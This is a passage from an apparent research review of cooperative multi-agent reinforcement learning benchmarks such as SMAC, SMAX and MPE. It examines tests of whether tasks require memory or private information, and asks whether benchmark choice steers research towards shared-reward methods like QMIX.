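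| MABrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| OvercookedV2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| **All** | **43.2%** | **70.3%** | **64.9%** | **81.1%** |

History–action relevance exceeded its baseline in all 37 scenarios, so agents' actions were always related to their past, but memory reliably improved the score in only 16. Because every scenario met the second condition of the memory test, the verdicts depend entirely on the difference in scores.

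A recurrent network can learn to ignore its memory, so the best recurrent policy can't be worse than the best memoryless one. Yet by median difference, the recurrent teams did worse in 14 scenarios, including nine of the 11 OvercookedV2 layouts. On `demo_cook_simple`, they scored about 61 points less. Recurrent networks are evidently harder to train on these tasks, which may hide a real benefit from memory.

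Memory is probably useful in OvercookedV2, because only one cook sees the recipe. However, the visible state of the kitchen may make memory unnecessary. If the informed cook puts the right ingredient into a pot, a partner who can see the pot doesn't need to recall anything.

### The particle games pass every test

MPE, the oldest and simplest set, was the only one in which every scenario passed all four tests. The differences between the three tasks fit their designs.

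- In speaker-listener, the measure of directed information was the highest of the three, above 0.15, as one would expect when one agent knows the target and the other has to move. Memory raised the return by a median of 14.8.
- In Spread, private information flow and history–action relevance were the highest. Agents see where their teammates are but not how fast they are moving, so remembering where a teammate was a moment ago shows which landmark it is heading for. Memory added 2.5 to the return.
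- In Reference, each agent can receive a message about its target at every step, and history–action relevance was the lowest, about 0.06. Memory still added 6.5.

The researchers also checked one of the measurements against behaviour. Observation–action relevance was higher in Spread than in Reference for memoryless IPPO agents, which suggests that the Spread agents rely more on what they see. When the researchers added random noise to the observations, returns fell further in Spread than in Reference, but this is only modest support because the comparison covers two tasks.

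MPE passes every test, but that doesn't make it a good way to compare methods. On the same three tasks, Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO and QMIX performed very similarly. On Reference and speaker-listener, MAPPO reached the same final score regardless of how many times it reused its data or how it divided the data into batches. These games seem to require reasoning from incomplete information, but too little of it to separate one good algorithm from another.

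### A flaw in the private-information test

SMACv2's designers wanted battles in which it matters which agent knows what. In the audit, however, two-thirds of the old maps and two-thirds of the new scenarios passed the test for this. The audit's researchers suggest that several old maps already had a meaningful flow of information between agents, and that the redesign may not have had the intended effect.

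This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the formula for private information flow gives exactly zero for any team whose agents act separately. An agent's action depends only on its own history, its current observation and some randomness. Once the history and observation are known, a teammate's history can't improve the prediction of that action, provided the agents make their random choices independently. (The same is true of action coupling between memoryless agents.) Positive values must come from approximation. The researchers replace the full history with a network's hidden state or a short window of recent steps, and they use a nearest-neighbour estimator, which can't fully account for high-dimensional data.

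Hanabi failed the test even though private information is central to the game, since each player sees exactly the cards that the other needs to know about. When a player gets a hint from a teammate, the hint becomes part of that player's own history, so the formula no longer counts it as the teammate's information.

The estimates may still contain useful information. The pass rate rose from 20% in Overcooked, where both cooks see everything, to 82% in OvercookedV2, which hides information by design. The researchers treat this as validating their measure. But they trained only IPPO on the original game, so each of its layouts had two chances to pass, while each OvercookedV2 layout had four. The equal scores on the old and new SMAX battles are thus poor evidence that the redesign failed.

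Ellis and colleagues measured the importance of private information more directly, without estimating entropy. Win rates fell sharply in their extended partial observability challenge, which shows that this information mattered.

### How the verdict on SMAX changed

In 2025, Tessera and colleagues trained only IPPO, on a single SMAX scenario, a SMACv2-style battle with five units. Recurrent teams beat memoryless ones by a wide margin. The researchers concluded that SMACv2's changes had created a task that needs memory and called the new maps a significant improvement, but they wanted tasks that rely more on history.

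A new-style battle alone couldn't show whether the old maps needed memory too. The 2026 audit included nine old maps, and memory helped on every one. On four of them (`2s3z`, `3s5z`, `8m` and `10m_vs_11m`), it added between 0.9 and 1.2 to the return, more than in any of the new scenarios, where the gain was between 0.2 and 0.5. This doesn't show that the new scenarios need memory less, because they may be so hard that teams rarely win with or without it, which would leave little room for a gap.

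The two papers also report conflicting results for Hanabi. In the 2025 paper, mutual information between observations and actions was 69% of its theoretical maximum in Hanabi and 22% in the SMAX battle. In the 2026 paper, the figures were 10% to 14% in Hanabi and about 30% in the same kind of battle for IPPO. The later paper divides by the actual uncertainty of the agents' actions instead of the theoretical maximum. The actual uncertainty can never exceed that maximum, so the new divisor can only raise a percentage. The fall in Hanabi must therefore come from the trained policies or the estimates, which is a reason to be wary of ranking benchmarks by these numbers.

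The score comparison was more consistent, with memory giving no significant advantage in Hanabi in either paper. In 2025, Tessera and colleagues took this to mean that players could solve the game with no notion of history, and they noted that their agents could see the whole discard pile. In 2026, they said that IPPO and MAPPO had failed to make meaningful use of recurrent networks. We can't tell from the scores whether the result is due to the game or the algorithms.

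### From SMAX back to StarCraft

None of the audit's battles took place in StarCraft II. SMAX represents units as discs, and Rutherford and colleagues changed more than the physics. Several of the differences bear on what an agent needs to know:

- SMAX uses the game's real sight and attack ranges, as SMACv2 does, even on the old maps.
- Its agents can see weapon cooldowns, which SMAC hides from them.
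- Its scripted enemies search for opponents and chase them, while SMAC's often let a fleeing unit go.
- Half of the return is always for damage and half for winning. On SMAC's `27m_vs_30m`, a team that acts at random gets about 10 points out of 20.

The audit's "old maps" therefore already include one of SMACv2's three changes and a more active opponent. They also leave out `corridor`, `MMM2` and every other map with units or terrain that SMAX lacks. On SMAC itself, Yu and colleagues chose memoryless networks for several maps. MAPPO won every game on one of these, `corridor`, so at least one super-hard map in the original benchmark doesn't need memory.

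Memory helped on all the old maps in SMAX, although teams could win many of them in SMAC using only the time step. Ellis and colleagues gave their agents the time step as an input, while the SMAX observations that Rutherford and colleagues describe don't include it. An agent in SMAX therefore needs memory to keep track of time, which a recurrent network can do by counting steps. Some of the benefit of memory may come from knowing the time, which requires no inference about hidden units or teammates.

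The choice of algorithms also limits the audit. The researchers tested no value-based method, and they gave each agent its own network to avoid complications in teams whose members have different roles. Most work on SMAC shares one network among all the agents, and sharing makes a large difference to MAPPO on some maps. On MPE, they tested only three cooperative tasks, and they list tuned settings for a fourth, Tag, but report no results for it.

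The researchers stress that they measured what trained policies do, not what an environment requires. If a memoryless team matches the best score anyone has achieved, that score doesn't require memory, but when teams with and without memory are equally mediocre, we can infer little about what a better team would need.

### What would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would train four kinds of team on the same maps, each with a little more information at the moment of acting.

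| Team | What each agent knows when it acts | What a gain over the row above would show |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | The time step and its own identity | – |
| Reactive | Also its current observation | The task requires reacting to events |
| Recurrent | Also its own past | The task requires memory |
| Pooled | Also everything its teammates have seen | Agents lack information that others have |

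The best possible returns have to rise or stay level down the table, because a team can always ignore extra information:

$$J^*_{\text{open-loop}} \le J^*_{\text{reactive}} \le J^*_{\text{recurrent}} \le J^*_{\text{pooled}}.$$

If the trained teams break this order, as the recurrent agents did in OvercookedV2, training has gone wrong and the gap can't be trusted. Giving every team the time step would also separate the benefit of remembering past observations from the benefit of counting steps.

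Researchers have measured parts of this table on different tasks. Ellis and colleagues compared open-loop teams on SMAC with teams that received their usual partial observations, and *AgentMixer* reports that seeing the full state during play hardly helped MAPPO on SMACv2. No single study covers all four teams on SMAC, SMACv2, SMAX and MPE, with QMIX as well as the PPO methods and with shared networks. If the gains in the last two rows were close to zero on most SMAC maps, stricter rules would make SMAC scores a more reliable measure of fighting skill but not of reasoning from incomplete information. Large gains on the maps that researchers use most would answer the main objection to keeping those maps.

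Policies that people can read offer another way to investigate this question. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a complete program for the SMAC map `3s5z_vs_3s6z`. Every unit runs its own copy, using only its own observation, its list of valid actions and its previous action. The program counts steps and records when the unit last fired and which enemies it has seen. It also follows a convention for searching, in which odd-numbered units start towards one side and even-numbered units towards the other. An experimenter could delete these features one at a time and see how many more battles the team loses, which is much harder to do with the hidden state of a neural network.

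## Does the choice of benchmark steer what is studied?

Critics of SMAC and MPE sometimes claim that the benchmarks steer research as well as leaving things out. They say that popular tasks reward certain behaviours, researchers build methods to produce those behaviours, and other behaviours go unstudied. If so, stricter rules and repaired maps would not fix the main harm. Defenders can answer that researchers who already cared about teams with one goal picked tasks that suited them.

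Other fields offer some precedents for steering. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes benchmarks that sponsors created to direct research. For example, the US standards agency NIST spent more than $6.5 million on a face recognition challenge between 1993 and 1998 because the Department of Defense wanted the technology. The paper also cites Nathan Ensmenger's history of computer chess, in which the methods that worked for chess came to dominate and researchers neglected other problems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports a related argument that a single dominant benchmark favours methods that already fit its quirks. It adds that having several benchmarks lets researchers pick the ones where their model does best. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) also argues that benchmarks can affect the direction and pace of research, but presents this partly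 as opinion. These are reasons to take the claim of steering seriously, but they aren't evidence about cooperative MARL.

### Which behaviours the tasks can show

Nobody seems to have counted which behaviours MARL papers test. The last column of this table instead shows how many of the 75 cooperative papers reviewed by Gorsane and colleagues ran a task where the behaviour helps.

| Behaviour | Can SMAC show it? | Can MPE show it? | Use in the 75 papers |
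|---|---|---|---|
| Focus fire | Yes, on most maps | No | 37 use SMAC, at least 11 of them the focus-fire map `6h_vs_8z` |
| Covering targets | Only as positioning in a fight | Yes, in Spread | At least 10 |
| Pursuit | Reversed: the enemy does the chasing | Yes, in Tag | At least 12 |
| Signalling | No messages, only actions | Yes, in speaker-listener and Reference | At least 5 |
| Deception | Barely: units can lure a script | Yes, in physical deception and covert communication | No count |
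| Bargaining | No | No | No count |
| Reciprocity | No | No | No count |
| Norms | No | No | No count |
| Adapting to strangers | Only if researchers swap the teammates | Only if researchers swap the teammates | No count |
| Responding to a learning opponent | No, the enemy follows a script | Yes, in the five adversarial tasks | No count |

SMAC and MPE can't be used to study bargaining, reciprocity or norms, because their agents either share a reward or have little to gain from the other side. MPE does have tasks for studying signalling, deception and opponents that learn.

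The table misses some of the work in the 75 papers, so "no count" doesn't mean that nobody in the sample studied the behaviour. Researchers also studied signalling on Traffic Junction, where cars have to cross an intersection without colliding. In a 2019 paper, Natasha Jaques and colleagues tested agents on the social dilemmas Clean Up and Harvest.

### The two particle games that researchers pick

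Within MPE, predator-prey is the most popular task, at 27.3%, followed by Spread at 22.7%. It isn't clear what these are percentages of. Gorsane and colleagues appear to mean the 33 papers that use MPE, but 22.7% of 33 is about seven and a half papers. If they mean all 75 papers, Spread comes to 17 papers but predator-prey to about 20 and a half.

Both percentages match 12 uses of predator-prey and 10 of Spread out of 44. The same appendix lists 12 tests of MADDPG on predator-prey and 10 on Spread, so the percentages may be based on MADDPG experiments rather than papers. If the 12 predator-prey tests come from 12 different papers, at least 36% of the MPE papers used predator-prey, and 27.3% is too low.

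Either way, the two tasks lead by a wide margin. Speaker-listener, the third most common choice for MADDPG, has five uses, so no deception or covert-communication task has more than five. Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG on all of these tasks in 2017. Later researchers could download the deception task along with the pursuit task, but they mostly used pursuit. The gap therefore comes partly from which tasks researchers choose to run, and a new benchmark wouldn't necessarily close it.

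The count also exaggerates the gap. Gorsane and colleagues meant to keep only papers that focus exclusively on cooperation, which would normally exclude a study of agents deceiving a learning opponent. They applied this rule loosely, since their list includes the MADDPG paper and another with "Cooperative and Competitive Tasks" in its title. But a sample chosen this way can't show how often researchers across MARL study deception.

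*VS-Bench* (2025), a test for models that process both images and text, classes MPE as a competitive game alongside Kuhn poker and Pong, and uses other games for mixed motives. Cooperative research still uses the familiar MPE tasks. *MASTARS* uses Tag, Spread and World communication, while Yu and colleagues' 2026 experiments use predator-prey, Spread and one task with opponents.

### How a contest becomes a team task

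Researchers can also remove a behaviour from a task without changing the task's name. Papoudakis and colleagues did this when they froze the opponents' policies in predator-prey and physical deception, so the opponents no longer learned. SMAC's scripted enemy doesn't learn either.

Suppose the team takes joint action $a$ in state $s$ and the opponent takes action $e$. If the opponent's policy $\pi_E$ never changes, the team faces an environment with the transition probabilities

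$$T'(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{e} \pi_E(e \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, e).$$

The opponent has disappeared into the rules of the world. What was a game between two sides is now a Dec-POMDP, and any method for shared rewards applies. (If the opponent has a memory, the state has to include it.)

Freezing the adversary is convenient, but it changes what the team has to learn. In physical deception, a learning adversary that follows the decoy too often will learn to ignore it, so the team has to keep varying its behaviour. A frozen adversary does not adapt, so the team only has to find a weakness in one fixed policy, though the experiment is still called a deception task.

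In battles, researchers can undo this with SMAC-Hard's option of a second learning team. A learning enemy would fill one row of the table above, but it wouldn't help with bargaining or reciprocity, since two armies trying to destroy each other have no common interest to bargain over.

### Methods that assume one reward

The link from tasks to methods is clearest in value decomposition. VDN and QMIX learn one value for the team and split it among the agents, so they need a single team reward. To use them on the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report, a researcher would have to add the two players' rewards together.

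| Player 1 | Player 2 | Separate rewards | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1, 1 | 2 |
| A | B | 5, 0 | 5 |
| B | A | 0, 5 | 5 |
| B | B | 3, 3 | 6 |

When the reward is the sum of both players' payoffs, switching from A to B always increases it, and QMIX would easily learn that both should play B. But using the sum removes the dilemma, because each player was tempted to play A by the higher payoff it would get for itself, and individual payoffs can't be seen in the sum.

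MADDPG keeps the dilemma, because each agent has a critic for its own reward. Player 1's critic would learn the values 1, 5, 0 and 3, and player 1 would learn to play A. Researchers can therefore use MADDPG to study the dilemma, although MADDPG doesn't solve it.

The 2025 review of benchmarks by Hu and colleagues sorts the families of methods in the same way. It rates value decomposition and COMA's family as suitable for shared-reward tasks and incompatible with every other kind, even tasks where agents have similar but separate rewards. It rates independent learning and centralised critics such as MADDPG's as suitable for all kinds. The review's text says that methods with centralised training don't fit competitive tasks, which contradicts its table and MADDPG's 2017 results. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) makes the same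 division in practice. It lists QMIX and COMA as methods for cooperative tasks only, and uses MADDPG and MAPPO for competitive and mixed tasks as well.

Sharing one network among all the agents is a second habit that suits the popular tasks. It can work for agents with different capabilities, contrary to what Lowe and colleagues wrote in 2017, since one shared network learned to play both healer and shooter on SMAC's `MMM2` map. Still, Papoudakis and colleagues cite evidence that sharing can become an information bottleneck when the agents differ.

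The original PyMARL code required agents to share a network and assumed that all their observations have the same shape. Observations in a StarCraft army do have the same shape, but in speaker-listener the speaker observes three numbers and the listener eleven. Papoudakis and colleagues removed both restrictions in EPyMARL, their extension of the code. EPyMARL supported only the particle games from PettingZoo's library, which also contains chess, Hanabi and Texas hold 'em, according to *Coopetition-Gym v1*. Papadopoulos and colleagues later connected the code to the rest of the library, though they used it to compare methods on fully cooperative tasks.

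The choice of benchmark does seem to steer what is studied, more through software than through scores. Researchers who started from PyMARL got shared rewards, a scripted enemy, and agents with observations and actions of the same shape by default. This influence also seems fairly easy to reverse, since two groups of researchers removed several of these limits by rewriting code.

### Which algorithms rose and fell

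If the benchmarks shape methods, that should be visible in which methods researchers use. The table combines the 75 papers collected by Gorsane and colleagues with the later set collected by Singh and colleagues. IAC (independent actor-critic) is an independent learner that also trains a critic.

| Method | Needs a shared reward? | Papers among the 75 | Papers from April to December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
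| QMIX | Yes | 35 (47%) | Still a leading baseline |
| MADDPG | No | 25 (33%) | 25.8% |
| VDN | Yes | 23 (31%) | No figure |
| COMA | Yes | 22 (29%) | None |
| Independent Q-learning | No | 20 (27%) | Independent learners declined |
| MAPPO | No | 10 (13%) | 16.1% |
| QPLEX | Yes | 10 (13%) | No figure |
| QTRAN | Yes | 8 (11%) | No figure |
| IAC | No | 8 (11%) | None |

About 61% of the uses in the third column involve methods that need a shared reward. That is expected, since the papers were selected for being about cooperation, so it is little evidence of whether the choice of benchmark steers research. The changes over time are more informative.

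Chance almost certainly doesn't explain COMA's disappearance. If 29% of papers still used it, a later set of this size would contain none less than once in 20,000 times. The evidence for the other changes is much weaker. MADDPG's share means 8 of the later papers used it, where about 10 or 11 would be expected, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. This count assumes 31 later papers, which fits the reported percentages better than the 29 that Singh and colleagues say they collected. MAPPO's apparent rise may not be real, because the method dates from 2021 and most of the 75 papers came out too early to use it.

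Singh and colleagues attribute the decline of COMA and MADDPG to poor results on the common benchmarks. If so, scores on SMAC and similar tasks influence research by determining which methods survive as baselines. But the scores didn't favour methods that need a shared reward. COMA, which needs one, disappeared after losing to a simple script on SMAC, while MAPPO, which can do without one, held its place after matching QMIX.

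Independent learners fit this explanation less well, because researchers were dropping independent baselines even though IPPO was strong on SMAC. Singh and colleagues regret this, because independent learners help show what a more elaborate method gains. They also warn that researchers are developing a narrower range of algorithms, with most new cooperative methods built on value decomposition.

How methods perform outside StarCraft is better evidence of steering. Two exploration methods, for example, earned no reward in Papadopoulos and colleagues' warehouse and kitchen tasks. Thirteen of the 75 papers tested only on SMAC, which harms shared-reward research itself, because readers can't know whether those papers' methods would also fail on other tasks.

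### Researchers who wanted shared rewards anyway

The preference for shared rewards is older than either benchmark. Dafoe and colleagues note that Sarit Kraus was already urging researchers in 1997 to study mixed motives as well as common interests. When Lowe and colleagues introduced the particle games' competitive tasks, they remarked that cooperative settings were the most studied. SMAC did not exist yet, and MPE had only just appeared, so neither can have caused the preference.

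The methods also came before SMAC, with COMA and VDN dating from 2017, QMIX from 2018 and SMAC from 2019. COMA's inventors tested it on StarCraft battles, and several of them later built SMAC. It is at least as accurate to say that the methods shaped the benchmark as the reverse.

Samvelyan and colleagues wanted shared rewards partly to avoid choosing opponents and partly because many practical systems have one manager who can set the goal. Researchers who agreed had a reason to pick SMAC, and they then chose for themselves what to study.

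Researchers do study bargaining and reciprocity, though perhaps not at the conferences and in the research groups where SMAC is the norm. One group published its social dilemmas in 2017, and others developed ways to evaluate competitive and mixed games in 2019. Hanabi became a standard test of hidden information, and in 2022 Meta's researchers reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and may betray them. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) covers both shared rewards and mixed motives. In the wider field of multi-agent systems, research on auctions and negotiation goes back to the 1990s.

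Some of the same people worked on both kinds of problem. Igor Mordatch helped create the particle games and was later an author of Melting Pot, the test suite for unfamiliar partners. So were Peter Sunehag, Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, who had worked on VDN. Jakob Foerster worked on COMA and SMAC, and also on Other-Play, the method for coordinating with strangers in Hanabi. Working on a shared-reward benchmark clearly didn't keep them from studying other problems. However, they are established researchers who build their own environments, and a doctoral student who needs a publishable comparison with QMIX has less freedom.

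Researchers' existing interests don't explain everything either. Some with no strong preference may have studied shared rewards because they could download the particle games but not the 2017 social dilemma games.

The examples that motivate papers also don't always match what the papers test. Samvelyan and colleagues open their paper with self-driving cars as an example of a multi-agent problem, but Dafoe and colleagues use ordinary traffic as their example of conflicting interests. If many papers motivate their work with mixed-motive examples and then test only on shared rewards, the researchers probably didn't set out to study shared rewards for their own sake.

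On present evidence, the benchmarks have affected how researchers work on shared-reward problems more than whether they work on them. The benchmarks and their code favoured certain assumptions, baselines and tuning habits, but nobody has shown that they drew a significant number of researchers away from mixed-motive problems.

### Data that could separate the two explanations

Most of the data needed for a better test already exists. *MARL dataset*, the public version of Gorsane and colleagues' records, lists each paper's authors, year, scenarios, algorithms and software libraries. It covers only cooperative settings, so the test would also need competitive and mixed-motive papers and a column for the reward structure. The two explanations imply different results for this expanded dataset.

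| What to measure | If benchmarks steer research | If researchers choose benchmarks to suit their problem |
|---|---|---|
| The same authors' papers before and after they first use SMAC | Authors who had studied mixed motives move to shared rewards | Authors were already studying shared rewards |
| Share of all MARL papers with a shared reward, year by year | Rises faster after SMAC's release in 2019 | Continues its earlier trend |
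| Mixed-motive papers after Melting Pot released its tasks in 2021 | Increase, including from newcomers | Come mostly from the same groups as before |
| Examples in a paper's introduction, compared with its tests | Often describe conflicting interests that the tests lack | Describe teams with one goal |
| Tasks chosen after a group adopts PyMARL | Shift towards SMAC | Were already StarCraft battles or similar |

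Comparing the same researchers' work over time would give the most convincing evidence, because it holds each person's interests roughly constant while the available tasks change. But people's interests also change for other reasons, such as a new job or supervisor. The yearly shares are easier to compute but harder to interpret, because the whole field was growing after 2019. Newcomers may have entered it because of SMAC, which would count as steering even if no established researcher changed direction.

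The easiest place to start would be the introductions of the 75 papers. Two people could read them in a few days and note whether the agents in each motivating example have one owner or several. They would need to agree on the rule in advance, since "traffic" can mean either a city's signals, which one authority controls, or the drivers waiting at them, who act separately.
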